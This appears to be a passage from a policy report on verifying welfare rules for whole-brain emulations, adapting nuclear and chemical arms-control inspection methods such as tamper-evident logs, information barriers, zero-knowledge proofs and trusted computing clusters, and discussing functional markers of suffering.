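The limit in the IAEA's Article 7 is a better starting point for a treaty than a test of relevance, because it depends on what inspectors need for credible assurance. Protecting only irrelevant secrets would leave most of what operators value unprotected, while inspectors would see almost nothing if operators could decide what was relevant. Under a rule like Article 7's, inspectors could examine a secret setting, while other rules controlled who saw it and whether any record of it left the building. Whether they could check the setting without learning how it works is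 a separate technical question.

### Nothing left to swab

Chemical and nuclear work tends to leave physical traces where it happens. Particles settle on surfaces and can survive a clean-up, as they apparently did at Marivan in Iran, and toxic chemicals break down into products that instruments can detect.

A computation changes the contents of memory, and later computations overwrite them. If an operator deletes a copy of an emulation along with its backups and logs, swabbing the server will not reveal that the copy ran. A forgotten backup or some other trace may survive by accident. The power company also has meter readings, the network provider has traffic totals, and customers have the finished work. These can show that the data center was busy, but not whether the emulations running there got any rest.

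Inspectors could still sample what was running when they arrived. A short recording of an emulation's activity might help show how it was doing at that moment, but not what had happened to it the week before. A complete sample would be a copy of the emulation, which the copying rule forbids without consent, and the IAEA's practice of taking three samples would require three copies.

Something has to replace the residue, and the likeliest substitute is a legal duty to preserve records. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, considers a similar duty for AI companies, which would record their code changes and computing work and give inspectors selected records on request. Scher expects companies to accept this more readily than auditors stationed in their offices, but considers it weaker evidence. An operator of emulations would have to preserve at least:

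- the times at which each emulation started, paused, changed speed and stopped
- every copy it made, with the recorded consent
- every deletion, with the review that approved it
- every change to software or settings that could affect what an emulation feels
- short recordings of activity, made at times the operator cannot predict

A missing record would have to count as a violation in itself. Otherwise an operator with something to hide would do best to delete the record and claim it was lost by accident.

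The operator could not keep a complete record. Hanson estimates that it could afford to save an archive copy every five subjective minutes, which is every 0.3 seconds at 1,000 times human speed. At 100 terabytes per copy, a day's archives of one emulation would fill nearly 29 million terabytes. Saving only the changes would reduce that, but inspectors would probably still have to rely on summaries and samples.

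To stop an operator from rewriting its records before an inspection, the inspectorate could collect a hash of each record when the operator creates it. The design by Cankaya and colleagues does this for network traffic, and it assumes that the operator stores the underlying data for as long as the agreement requires. A matching hash proves that nobody has altered a record since, but the record could have been false when it was created, so some entries would have to come from a source outside the operator's control, possibly logs made by secure chips.

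Random checks of these records would work well against widespread cheating. If a share *p* of the records is false, the chance that *k* random checks find at least one false record is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 checks have a 96 percent chance of catching an operator who falsifies one record in 1,000, however many records there are. If only one record in a million is false, the same checks have a 0.3 percent chance of catching the operator, and inspectors would need about three million checks for a 95 percent chance. An agreement on AI training could probably tolerate that, because so little cheating is unlikely to matter. In a welfare audit, however, the one false record might be the only trace of a mistreated emulation.

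### The building is a poor unit

A challenge inspection starts with a perimeter marked on a map. At a chemical plant, much of the evidence is inside that perimeter, including the tanks, the staff and many of the records. An operator of emulations could have its managers in one country, rent servers in two others and sell the emulations' work in a fourth. The Chemical Weapons Convention provides for a "host state" separate from the inspected state, but not for emulations that can be moved to another country overnight. Even in the right building, inspectors might find that the data center's owner did not know what its customers were running, and that most of the machines belonged to companies with no emulations.

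Large computing jobs can also run in several places at once. Scher and Thiergart describe an AI training run that uses 20 data centers with 5,000 chips each instead of one with 100,000. They argue that a government set on cheating could afford this even if it cost 30 percent more. Emulation labor would be easier to divide because each emulation is already a separate worker.

A single fast emulation probably could not run on computers that are very far apart. Signals between distant parts of a brain often take around 10 milliseconds. At 1,000 times human speed, they would have to arrive in 10 microseconds, and in that time light travels about two kilometers through optical fiber. The emulation's hardware would have to fit on one campus, though the other emulations it works with could run anywhere.

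Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips more than buildings. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced AI chips, so inspectors could follow new ones from the factory to the rack. This would help with emulations while they needed such chips, which may not be forever. A welfare treaty could also require each operator to keep records accounting for every emulation it ran, wherever the machines were.

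### How feasible are the inspections?

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection of data centers as "currently deployable", but notes that it takes a lot of labor and cannot provide continuous monitoring. It also cites a four-level scheme for AI audits whose highest level includes short-notice inspections, destructive tests of sample hardware and continuous monitoring for deception. The scheme's designers do not yet consider that level feasible.

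Wasil and colleagues add that an inspection needs the host's agreement, which may give it time to conceal a violation, and that a company can change or hide software much faster than hardware. Scher and Thiergart's estimates follow the same pattern, with checks on hardware ready sooner than most checks on what it is doing:

| Method | Feasibility | Time to design and introduce |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips in known data centers | High | Under 1 year |
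| Monitoring doors and perimeters | High | Under 2 years |
| Recognizing types of work from power use and similar signs, after temporary access to the code | High | Under 2 years |
| Re-running part of the declared work to check it | Medium | 1–5 years |
| Building a data center that both sides trust for the re-running | Medium | 1–6 years |

These figures assume political will like that in the United States after the September 11 attacks. Scher and Thiergart call their assumptions very optimistic and have low confidence in most of the estimates. If emulations are conscious, re-running a painful shift to check it would also make an emulation go through it twice.

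### Finding the sites nobody declared

Scher considers secret data centers the hardest problem in verifying limits on AI research. How hard they are to find depends mostly on their size. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared sites by computing power, measured in Nvidia's H100 AI chips:

| Computing power | Electricity | What is visible outside |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual for a building this small |
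| 1,000 H100s | 1 megawatt | Chillers like those on a hospital or hotel |
| 100 H100s | 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary air-conditioning units on a 12-meter container |

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could find most sites of 10,000 H100s or more, mainly from satellite images, and that detection gets much harder below that size. The threshold is based on a single analysis, in which software found every data center above 10 megawatts but missed all four of the smaller ones. It also assumes that nobody is trying to hide. If someone is, they cannot rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. They estimate that about a million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips have no traceable owner.

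Proposed agreements can set far lower thresholds. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) draws on arms treaties that pair national intelligence gathering with challenge-like inspections. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it would require monitoring of any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, even though satellites cannot reliably find a cluster 100 times that size.

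Much of the research avoids this difficulty by considering only very large projects. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) consider only projects that run thousands of chips for months. They warn that smaller projects could hide within the margin of error of power sensors, and need so few people that there may be no whistleblower. Running finished AI models takes far fewer chips than training them, and Scher concludes that inspectors would have to monitor nearly every cluster to be confident that nobody was using a model for forbidden research. An emulation operator's daily work would be more like running finished models than training new ones.

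By these figures, satellites could probably find the 20,000 processors in Schons's estimate for a human-scale model, if they resemble H100s. Once emulations were cheap enough to employ, a single container might hold several. An AI agreement can ignore small violations if only large projects are dangerous, but welfare rules can't, because they protect each emulation. The size of a hidden site still limits the total harm. If running costs rise in proportion to speed, as Hanson expects, the same hardware can run 1,000 emulations at human speed or one at 1,000 times that speed. Both add up to 1,000 years of experience per calendar year, so running emulations faster would not raise that limit.

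Methods for monitoring hardware that inspectors already know about depend least on scale. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that inspectors can monitor known chips one by one, so the monitoring does not become weaker just because a violation is smaller. For AI models in use, Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping the model's files in a few very secure data centers and watching those closely. An inspectorate could similarly require operators to keep brain scans and emulation software in registered facilities. Operators would want much of this security anyway, because they fear mind-theft. But it would also have to stop the operator, who normally controls access, from taking out a copy.

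## How could inspectors check an emulation without learning how the system works?

Inspectors could have a sealed computer examine an emulation and show them only whether it passed an agreed test. Nuclear scientists have worked on the same idea since the 1990s, because an inspector who confirms that an object is a warhead must not learn how to build one. Their devices work in the laboratory, but Kowitt, Moore and colleagues note in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (2026) that no state has yet tried to verify the dismantling of warheads under an agreement with another state. In a data center, this approach would protect brain scans and software well, but small design choices less well. Unlike with warheads, inspectors who check an emulation's work by running it again may also make it suffer again.

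### A machine that sees the secret

Inspectors can detect plutonium and uranium by their radiation, but a full measurement of a warhead's radiation would also reveal much of its design. An information barrier is equipment that takes the full measurement and displays only an agreed result, such as a green light for a pass or a red light for a fail. The OPCW's blinding software similarly limits what inspectors see when they analyze chemical samples.

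Russia, the United States and the IAEA tried to put such barriers to use in the Trilateral Initiative, which ran from 1996 to 2002. The two countries wanted to place plutonium from their weapons programs under permanent IAEA monitoring while it was still in secret shapes. Shea, in *The Trilateral Initiative*, describes the work from the inside, since he headed the IAEA's office for it. The participants first looked for an instrument that could measure anything but was incapable of picking up secrets. They found none, so they settled on sensitive instruments behind a barrier. A sealed container would pass if:

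- it held plutonium
- it held at least ten times as much plutonium-239 as plutonium-240, which marks the material as weapons-grade
- the plutonium weighed more than a minimum agreed for that facility

The participants chose not to confirm that the object was a warhead part, because that would have raised much greater security concerns. This made the task achievable, but Glaser, Barak and Goldston point out in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (2012) that once the two sides agree on thresholds, the host knows exactly which kinds of cheating will go unnoticed. The host could remove some plutonium from a part and still pass, as long as it left more than the minimum. The alternative is a template test, which compares each item with a warhead that inspectors already believe is genuine, such as one they picked at random from missiles in service.

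By November 2001 the two countries were close to a model agreement, but the project had lost political support. The new Bush administration did not support the disarmament agenda that included the initiative, and Putin's government was less keen than its predecessor. They closed the project in 2002 and called it a success. The final report found no technical problem that would stop the IAEA from doing the work. Shea had reason to present his own project favorably, but scientists later demonstrated a prototype, in 2009.

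### Whose machine is it?

With an information barrier, the inspector no longer has to trust the host about the warhead, but both sides have to trust the machine that measures it. The host fears that the machine leaks, perhaps by storing the full measurement in its memory for the inspector to collect later. The inspector fears that the host has rigged it. In Princeton Engineering's *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019), Alexander Glaser says that a host who owns the weapon, builds the machine and controls the room "can design a machine that always gives you a green light". Specialists call the host's check for leaks certification and the inspector's check for rigging authentication. Each is fairly easy alone, but doing both is hard because each side wants to be the last to handle the machine.

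One remedy is for the host and inspector to design the inspection device together. In a presentation to NPT members, the UK government (2012) reported that Britain and Norway had agreed on a design in 2009 and that each country had built a prototype. A shared design does not show that a particular unit follows it, so the two sides can also make several copies. The host examines them all, and the inspector then picks one at random to use and another to take home and dismantle. If the host rigged one of ten copies, there would be a one-in-ten chance that the inspector would use it and the same chance that the inspector would dismantle it.

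Kowitt and colleagues suggest a version in which the inspectors supply *n* copies and the host destroys all but two, which both sides then use interchangeably. They put the chance of undetected tampering at no more than 2/[*n*(*n* − 1)], which is the chance that two rigged copies are the two that survive. For ten copies, that is about 2 percent. But if only one of the ten were rigged, it would survive 20 percent of the time, and one may be enough to steal a secret.

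Taking a unit apart helps only if people can understand what they find, and modern chips contain millions of parts too small for X-ray imaging to resolve. In *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (2019), Kütt and Glaser wrote that almost thirty years of research had not produced a widely accepted inspection system, because it was hard to show that a device had no hidden switches. They proposed going back to the 6502, a simple processor from the 1970s.

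Kowitt and colleagues went further and used no digital electronics. Their circuit has about 500 ordinary parts, large enough to check one by one, and the raw signal passes through only 15 of them. It counts neutrons that have passed through a sample. Uranium-235 absorbs neutrons of certain speeds, so fewer arrive at certain moments. The circuit counts arrivals in one short window when this absorption occurs and another when it does not, and shows each total on a row of lights. Dividing one count by the other gave 0.372 for highly enriched uranium, which stood in for a genuine warhead part, and 0.482 for a fake made of depleted uranium. A gap that large would arise by chance about once in a billion tests. The researchers have not yet tried plutonium or realistic shapes, and inspectors would also need to check the neutron source and detector.

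This simplicity is possible because the test is so limited. A machine that could evaluate a brain emulation would need modern chips, which neither side can fully inspect.

### Proof without a measurement

Glaser, Barak and Goldston found a way to avoid measuring the secret. They borrowed the idea of a zero-knowledge proof, which lets one person convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

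Suppose Alice has two bags of marbles and wants to prove to Bob that both hold the same number, without telling him the number. For each of ten pairs of buckets, she picks a large random number and pours that many marbles into both buckets. Bob chooses nine pairs and counts the marbles. If the buckets in each pair match, Alice empties one bag into each bucket of the tenth pair, and Bob counts the totals. Equal totals mean that the bags held the same number of marbles, but Bob can't work out that number because he never learned how many marbles were already in the tenth pair. To hide a difference between the bags, Alice would have to rig one pair in advance, and she would have a one in ten chance that Bob left that pair uncounted.

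With warheads, neutrons take the place of marbles:

1. The host privately loads sets of detectors with a negative of the warhead's neutron picture, so that the count is higher wherever the warhead blocks more neutrons.
2. The inspector decides at random which set goes behind the reference warhead and which goes behind each item under test.
3. A neutron beam passes through each item and adds its picture to the negative.
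4. If the item matches, the two cancel out and every detector ends up with about the same total, as if nothing had stood in the beam.

The inspector can look at this result because a blank picture contains no secrets. A host with a fake could prepare a negative to match it, but the inspector might put that negative behind the genuine warhead. According to slides by Glaser (2015), with one reference and one test item, inspectors can be 50 percent confident after one round and 95 percent after five. An uneven picture would reveal something about the warhead, so the host's secrets are safe only if it follows the rules, which gives it another reason not to cheat.

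Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016) ran the first physical test in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*. Blocks of steel and aluminum under a hood stood in for the warhead. The detectors held a liquid in which neutrons make bubbles, so there were no electronics to tamper with. The matching item produced about 1,200 bubbles in each detector. Three altered arrangements stood out. A fourth, with one steel block swapped for aluminum, was harder to spot, and the researchers recommended a stricter test or more repeats for changes that small. They also calculated that with ten items and a 10 percent chance of missing a mismatch, a cheating host would have a 19 percent chance of passing one round.

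Engel and Danagoulian (2019), in *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances*, hid the warhead's composition by placing a filter of unknown composition in the beam. Inspectors could work out at most the combined mass and isotopes of the warhead and the filter. Kowitt and colleagues added a similar foil to their analog circuit so that even the two counts would reveal little.

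All these methods prove that one object matches another. No emulation could serve as the reference for good treatment, because different people have different brains, and two identical emulations might both be suffering. Matching could confirm that every machine runs an approved version of the software, but comparing hashes would be easier. Inspectors can't learn how an operator treats an emulation unless something looks inside it.

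### Into the data center

Baker and colleagues propose a "trusted cluster", a small group of computers that each side secures against the other. The inspectors supply and guard the chips, so that the operator cannot fake the results. The operator guards the room around them, screens people on their way out, blocks radio signals and limits how much data can leave. Adapted to emulations, an audit might go like this:

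1. Long before any inspection, the operator gives the inspectorate hashes of its software, its logs and the saved states of its emulations.
2. The inspectors choose at random what to test.
3. The operator loads those files into the cluster, which confirms that they match the hashes.
4. The cluster runs tests that both sides have agreed on.
5. The operator checks that only the agreed answers leave the room.

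The cluster would be hard to build. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing "a tall order". Schons's estimate of 20,000 graphics processors for a human-scale model would apply here too, though a smaller cluster with enough memory could do the same work more slowly. The model should give the same results at any speed if it receives the same inputs.

Cryptographers call hashes used in this way commitments. Short entries need a secret random number mixed in before hashing. Without it, an inspector who knew that an entry could only be "working" or "resting" could hash both words and see which one matched.

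*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) presents a system for tracking warheads. Every time a warhead moves or changes status, the country that owns it adds a cryptographic commitment to that warhead's chain of records, along with a zero-knowledge proof that the change complies with the treaty. The other country can later challenge an entry, and the owner must then reveal its contents. Each commitment combines an American and a Russian hash function, so neither country has to rely on the other's alone. Researchers showed a prototype to the US State Department in 2023.

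Three of the four sample welfare rules would suit this system, because rest, copying and deletion are events in a log. An operator could prove that no emulation in its committed log had exceeded the limit on subjective time without revealing how fast any of them ran, which is the efficiency figure it most wants to hide. The fourth rule, on pain, concerns activity inside the brain model, and a proof covering all of that activity would probably be far too large to compute.

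The log could still be false. Perry and Zhukov argue that governments keep accurate warhead databases because they cannot risk losing a warhead, and that spies or satellites might expose a fake second set. An operator also needs accurate schedules for billing and allocating its hardware. But satellites cannot show which emulation is on which server, so the operator could keep a true log for itself and commit to a false one with less risk of being caught. Logs generated by trusted hardware would be harder to fake.

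Inspectors could also re-run part of the recorded work. They would load a saved state and the recorded inputs into the cluster, compute the next stretch, and check whether the result matched what the operator reported. This would bring customer data into the cluster, because an emulation's inputs include its messages from clients. Small random variations in the chips can also keep an accurate record from matching exactly. Baker and colleagues think operators could control these variations without much overhead for finished AI models, but nobody knows whether that would hold for brain emulations.

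They also warn that a cheat could join pieces of different runs and present them as one. Random checks would probably miss the join. For an emulation, the join might mark the violation, where the operator deleted an exhausted copy and carried on from a rested one. They propose checking every segment with a test that needs little computation. In a brain record, that could mean scanning the whole shift for an abrupt jump in activity.

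### Which of these methods exist?

Baker and colleagues group the methods for verifying AI rules into six layers. The last column of the table applies them to emulations, which their study does not discuss.

| Layer | State in 2025 | Possible use in a welfare audit |
|---|---|---|
| Security features built into chips | Partly in use, but attackers have often broken them | Signed logs of what ran |
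| Taps on the cables between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware | Comparing traffic with the declared work |
| Power meters and other sensors, plus re-running | Technical problems unsolved | Finding unexplained computation |
| Whistleblower programs | Ready to use | Reports from human staff |
| Interviews with staff | Ready to use | Finding inconsistent accounts |
| National intelligence | In use | Finding undeclared sites |

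The chip features include Confidential Computing, which lets two parties run an agreed program on data that neither shows the other. The UK AI Security Institute has tried it in confidential safety tests with the AI company Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined. But Intel counted 55 weaknesses found in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of this and related technology. Baker and colleagues conclude that determined cheats could probably get around all the technical layers until research makes substantial progress.

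The traffic recorder that Cankaya and colleagues designed in 2026 could strengthen the network layer, but it would not show what passes between chips inside the building.

The verification layers that are ready now depend on human staff, and an operator of emulations might have very few. Its main witnesses would be the emulations, whose memories it controls. Scher and Thiergart suggest that physical access can often stand in for missing technology. That is reasonable for AI treaties between governments, but here physical access would show inspectors how the system works, which the technology was supposed to hide.

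### Two hundred answers, two hundred bits

If a sealed cluster worked perfectly, the inspectors would still learn something from its answers. Suppose they ask *k* questions, each with *m* possible answers. There are *m*^*k* possible sets of answers, so the answers can reveal at most

*k* log₂(*m*) bits,

however cleverly the inspectors choose their questions. Two hundred yes-or-no answers therefore reveal at most 200 bits. They usually reveal much less, because an answer that everyone expected tells the inspectors little. If they were already 99 percent sure of a pass, a pass gives them about 0.015 bits.

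The limit holds only if the inspectors receive nothing but the answers. If a test can also end in an error message, each question has three possible outcomes and the limit rises to 317 bits. If instead every answer is yes or no but the inspectors can tell in which of 64 seconds it arrived, the limit rises to 1,400 bits. The cluster should therefore release all its answers together at a fixed time.

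Letting each inspection reveal at most 200 bits protects large secrets very well. A 100-terabyte brain scan holds 800 trillion bits, so copying one would take four trillion inspections. Emulation software is much smaller but still far larger than 200 bits.

Limiting inspectors to yes-or-no answers is poor protection for a secret that fits in a few bits. Suppose an operator spent years finding the best combination of time step, numerical precision and level of detail per neuron, with 16 options for each setting. Twelve yes-or-no answers would be enough to identify the best of the 4,096 combinations. By repeatedly asking whether an emulation ran faster than some chosen speed, an inspector could find its speed to one part in a million with 20 questions.

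Operators and inspectors should therefore agree on the questions as well as their number. "Did any emulation exceed the legal limit?" reveals little about an honest operator, whereas "Is the time step below 0.1 milliseconds?" reveals a design choice. If the law set the thresholds, inspectors couldn't work out an exact value by asking about one threshold after another. But a dishonest operator would also know how far it could go, as in the Trilateral Initiative. That matters little for the rest rule, where staying just under the limit is legal. It matters more for pain, where any threshold would be a rough guess about what an emulation feels. Baker and colleagues describe the same tension in AI tests, which are easier to cheat on the more an operator knows about them. They suggest limiting what a secret test may do instead of always disclosing it.

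### How much should inspectors see?

Without a sealed cluster, each level of access that would prove more about treatment would also expose more of the operator's business:

| Access | What it could establish | What it would expose |
|---|---|---|
| Output only: conversation and finished work | Whether the emulation responds normally; little about how it feels | Customer work and private conversation |
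| Internal measurements: speed, pauses, activity in parts of the model | Running time, rest, and possible signs of distress | Efficiency and how the software represents a brain |
| Full code and saved states | Whether the software hides or alters feelings, and whether the records are true | Enough to copy both the product and the person |

Internal measurements would be enough to check compliance with the rest rule if inspectors could trust the instruments. But inspectors would need full access to find code that suppresses an emulation's complaints.

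A sealed cluster would make this choice easier, because the machine could have full access while the people outside saw only its answers. Baker and colleagues describe outputs ranging from a single yes or no to unlimited intermediate results, with options in between such as flagging the parts of a record that need a closer look. They also compare three kinds of auditor. Fixed tests reveal the least, but their designers have to foresee every trick. Human auditors can follow up on what they find, but they remember it afterwards, so one proposal would physically isolate volunteers. AI auditors could follow up and then have their memories wiped. AI agents could carry out long software tasks by 2026, but the operator would still have to be sure that the wipe was complete. Using an emulation as the auditor would be self-defeating, since wiping its memory is the kind of treatment the audit is meant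 to check.

Audits could reasonably start with fixed tests and yes-or-no answers, and let auditors see more only after a failed test. A false alarm would then make an innocent operator lose some secrecy.

### The emulation's own secrets

Counting bits protects the emulated person even less, because one bit can reveal whether she plans to leave the company or has ever betrayed a friend. A cluster that holds her complete state could in principle search it for such facts.

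The agreed tests should read only the activity that a welfare rule concerns, and never search for particular memories. The operator's access to results should also be limited. If the cluster reported that a named emulation was in distress, the operator could edit or delete it before anyone acted, so results about individuals should go to the inspectors first.

A law could also require a second key to open an emulation's saved state, so that neither the operator nor the inspectorate could open it alone. An outside representative would be a safer holder of that key than the emulation, because anything the emulation remembers is stored on the operator's machines. But the key would protect only stored copies, because a running emulation has to be readable to the hardware that runs it. The operator could therefore read it while it ran, unless the hardware was built to block the operator's access.

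Warhead researchers have looked at stronger protection. *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, *Nature*, 2014) suggests that its approach could compare personal data without measuring it, which might let inspectors confirm that the emulation on a server is the one on the list. *Homomorphic inference of deep neural networks for zero-knowledge verification of nuclear warheads* (2023) proposes verifying warheads by computing on encrypted data. In theory, a cluster could test an encrypted emulation in the same way without revealing its memories, but such computing has been so slow that testing a whole brain this way looks infeasible for now.

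### Would re-running a record repeat the suffering?

If computing a shift caused suffering the first time, re-running it in an audit for suffering would presumably cause that suffering again.

The cautious course is to treat a re-run of an emulation as a real experience, because nobody can currently test whether it is one. An exact repeat might add no new experience, since it has the same thoughts in the same order. But that view implies that an operator who had tortured an emulation once could replay the session a million times and do no further harm. It also implies that whether an emulation suffers in one building depends on what has already happened in another. Re-runs may not be exact anyway, because small differences between chips could grow until the emulation has thoughts that nobody has had before.

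Re-running an emulation would cause harm mainly where the operator had lied. Inspectors do not need to re-run a stretch that the operator logged as painful, because the operator has already admitted the pain. They would re-run stretches logged as ordinary work, so if the operator was honest, the emulation would repeat only ordinary work.

The total subjective time depends on the length of each stretch. Cankaya and colleagues use 3,200 random checks as an example. If each check covered the five minutes between Hanson's archive copies, together they would take 11 days of subjective time. If each covered one second, they would take 53 minutes.

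Inspectors might be able to check much shorter segments. At moments the operator cannot predict, it could save the model's state before and after a single time step, and the cluster could recompute that step. At 0.1 milliseconds per step, 3,200 checks would add up to about a third of a second, spread over many emulations, which is probably too brief for any of them to feel. The cluster could also re-run a few thousand neurons at a time, feeding them the recorded signals from the rest of the brain. Nobody has tried either method on an emulation. With either one, inspectors would also need the scan for abrupt jumps, because a 12-hour shift has 432 million steps and an operator could swap in a rested copy by faking only one.

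Some disputes might still require a full re-run, for instance if an operator insisted that an emulation had felt nothing during hours that look like agony in the recording. Repeating an hour of pain could be justified if it ended years of pain for others. But the re-run would put a new copy through that hour, so the copying rule would require recorded consent, which would come from someone other than the copy that suffered. Switching off the cluster afterwards would delete that copy, so the deletion rule would require a review.

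## What would count as evidence that an emulation is being mistreated?

Operating records could show that an operator had broken the rules on rest, copying or deletion. It would be much harder to show that an emulation was in pain. Inspectors would have to rely on the emulation's own reports and on functional markers, which are measurable patterns in its activity taken as signs of a state such as pain. Using these markers assumes that an emulation feels what a person with the same brain activity would feel, which nobody can currently test.

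Weapons inspectors look for things that are easier to identify than mistreatment. Chemical inspectors test for compounds on an agreed list, and nuclear inspectors look for particles of uranium or plutonium. They may disagree about what a finding means, as they could with chlorine in Syria, but they can at least agree that the substance is chlorine. They can also test an instrument on a sample whose contents they already know.

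Nobody has a reference sample of suffering against which to check a welfare test. Xiao, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that no independent test, and no failure in use, can reveal whether a measure of AI welfare tracks anything. The problem is a little less severe for emulations, because researchers can develop brain markers in humans, who can say when something hurts. They would still have to show that the markers mean the same thing in software.

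### Three kinds of evidence

The table matches the three kinds of evidence to the four sample rules.

| Rule | Operating records | Functional markers | The emulation's own report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rest | Hours run and hours of work assigned | Signs of fatigue or sleep | Whether it got any rest that it remembers |
| Pain | Edits and inputs likely to cause pain | The main evidence | Complaints, or a denial |
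| Copying | Number of copies and recorded consents | Little use | Whether it agreed, and under what pressure |
| Deletion | Copies ended and reviews held | Little use | Nothing from the deleted copy, perhaps something from its colleagues |

The main weakness of self-report is that the operator may have edited or coerced the emulation. Its account is therefore most useful when inspectors can compare it with other evidence. Robert Long, who founded the research group Eleos AI, told the podcast host Rodriguez about a language model that described being lonely between conversations. Long does not dismiss such claims, but he sees reasons to doubt this one. A language model does no processing for a conversation that has ended, so it is hard to see when it could have felt lonely.

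If an emulation complained of a lonely weekend, inspectors could check the log of when it ran and how fast. If the log showed that the operator had paused it from Friday to Monday, either the complaint was mistaken or someone had tampered with the emulation's memory or the log. If the log showed it running at high speed, the emulation might have experienced years alone.

### Which rules need no theory of consciousness?

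Inspectors could check the rules on rest, copying and deletion without deciding whether emulations feel anything. They can calculate an emulation's "subjective time" from the number of time steps the computer has run, even if the emulation experiences nothing. Legislators would have to define rest, perhaps as time with no assigned work or as time spent asleep. Recordings of human brain activity show when a person is asleep, so recordings of a faithful emulation's activity should show sleep too.

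Inspectors can check that a consent or a review is on file for each copy or deletion, but it is harder to tell whether the consent was free. An operator might have told the emulation that it would stay switched off until it agreed. Whether consent was free depends on what pressure the emulation was under and what it knew, and courts already answer such questions about people without a theory of consciousness.

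Legislators could treat part of the pain rule in the same way by banning specific acts. They might forbid operators to send signals into the simulated nerve pathways that carry pain, or to disable an emulation's ability to report distress. Inspectors could check the records and software for both. Choosing which acts to ban would still require a view about what hurts an emulation, but legislators would make that judgment once and in public, so inspectors would not have to make it separately at every site.

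A list of banned acts, like the chemical treaty's lists, would miss whatever its drafters had not foreseen. An operator that motivated its workers with dread instead of pain might not break any rules. Inspectors would need evidence about the emulation's state, whatever had caused it, to catch this.

### Reading an emulation's feelings from its activity

Brad Saad and Adam Bradley have proposed a way to get such evidence. Saad (2023), in *Digital Suffering*, calls it Access Monitor Prevent, or AMP. It works in three steps:

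1. Access: developers may create an advanced digital system only if they can show that any experiences it has would resemble a human's.
2. Monitor: they find out which functional states the system is likely to enter when in use.
3. Prevent: they keep it out of any state that has the functional markers of suffering in humans.

The access step relies on the "dancing qualia" argument, which the philosopher David Chalmers developed. Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the way red looks. The argument runs as follows:

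1. A woman looks at a red apple while scientists replace her neurons, one at a time, with chips that do the same job. Eventually her whole brain is silicon.
2. Suppose the silicon brain has a very different experience, so that the apple looks green to it.
3. Then somewhere in the series there must be two nearby stages between which the color changes. Nearby stages differ in no more than a tenth of the brain.
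4. The scientists could switch that part back and forth between neurons and chips, and the apple would flip between red and green.
5. Because the chips do the same job as the neurons, the woman would notice nothing. If anyone asked, she would say that she was still looking at a red apple.
6. It is implausible that a rational person could miss such a change. The silicon brain's experience is therefore probably similar to the original one.

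Chalmers used the argument to support functionalism, the view that any two systems with the same functional organization have the same experiences. Saad and Bradley draw a narrower conclusion, limited to systems that a normal human brain could become through a gradual series of working replacements. The replacements only have to be possible under the laws of nature. Saad and Bradley expect this claim to be less controversial, though they acknowledge that it conflicts with some versions of integrated information theory, a well-known theory of consciousness.

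The conclusion is also conditional: if the silicon brain is conscious, its experience is similar. This would still be useful to an inspector, because a marker of agony in an emulation would mean either agony or no experience at all, and probably not delight.

Step 3 looks like the weakest part. If the change from red to green were spread evenly over ten replacements, each switch would shift the color by only a tenth, and the woman might well miss it. Saad and Bradley accept that the argument fails for slight differences in experience, so it depends on one large jump somewhere.

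In the thought experiment, each chip works at normal speed among living neurons, whereas an emulation in a data center is software on shared processors. If it ran at 1,000 times human speed, it could not exchange signals with a living brain. Applying the argument to such an emulation also requires assuming that neither the shared processors nor the speed changes the experience.

### Why emulations, and with what limits?

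AMP favors emulations because developers build them to copy the brain's organization. Early AI programmers wrote explicit rules, and today's developers train networks until they perform well. Saad and Bradley think neither method is likely to produce a system organized like a human mind, so nobody could use human markers to tell what it felt. They conclude that there is a moral reason to develop emulations before other advanced digital minds. This conclusion depends heavily on the third step, because an emulation is also the kind of system most likely to suffer as people do.

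They concede several limits:

- Developers would have to show that an emulation passes the test before they create it. They could not build the series of half-replaced brains to find out, because AMP would not yet allow those systems either. Saad and Bradley call verification "a formidable technical problem", which becomes harder as systems become more complicated.
- Scientists have no systematic catalog of the functional markers of human experience, although they have found some striking correlations.
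- The basic test covers only emulations that match rational adults without psychiatric disorders, cognitive impairments or drugs in their system. The emulation of a severely depressed person would fall outside it, though it might need protection most.
- AMP forbids even slight suffering, which might rule out some useful systems altogether. The two philosophers consider allowing limited suffering in lives that are worth living, but they worry that one exception would lead to worse ones.

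Under AMP, developers look for these markers to prevent suffering. An inspectorate could use the same markers to detect suffering, though inspectors would mostly arrive after it had occurred. A welfare law could also accept some distress, as employment law does for people.

Saad and Bradley also distinguish pain from suffering, which the sample pain rule does not. People who enjoy very spicy food seek out mild pain, and it does them no obvious harm. Read literally, the rule would forbid an operator to give an emulation spicy virtual food. A better rule would ban suffering, meaning unpleasant experiences that are wrong to cause without a good enough reason. Inspectors would then need a marker of unpleasantness. A marker of pain would not be enough, because people with pain asymbolia, a rare condition, feel pain but do not mind it.

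### Better safe than sorry

Sandberg proposes a simpler rule for the same uncertainty. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, he expects no agreement on whether software can suffer and "no easy way to prove it", so he recommends assuming that emulated animals might be as conscious and sentient as real ones, and treating them in ways that avoid pain. *Ethics of brain emulations* (Sandberg, 2014) similarly proposes judging the treatment of virtual animals by analogy.

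The same reasoning should apply at least as strongly to people. If a procedure would hurt the person who was scanned, inspectors should assume that it hurts the emulation. This principle settles what inspectors should presume when they find a marker of pain, but it does not help them detect pain. An operator claiming that its emulations felt nothing would have to produce the evidence.

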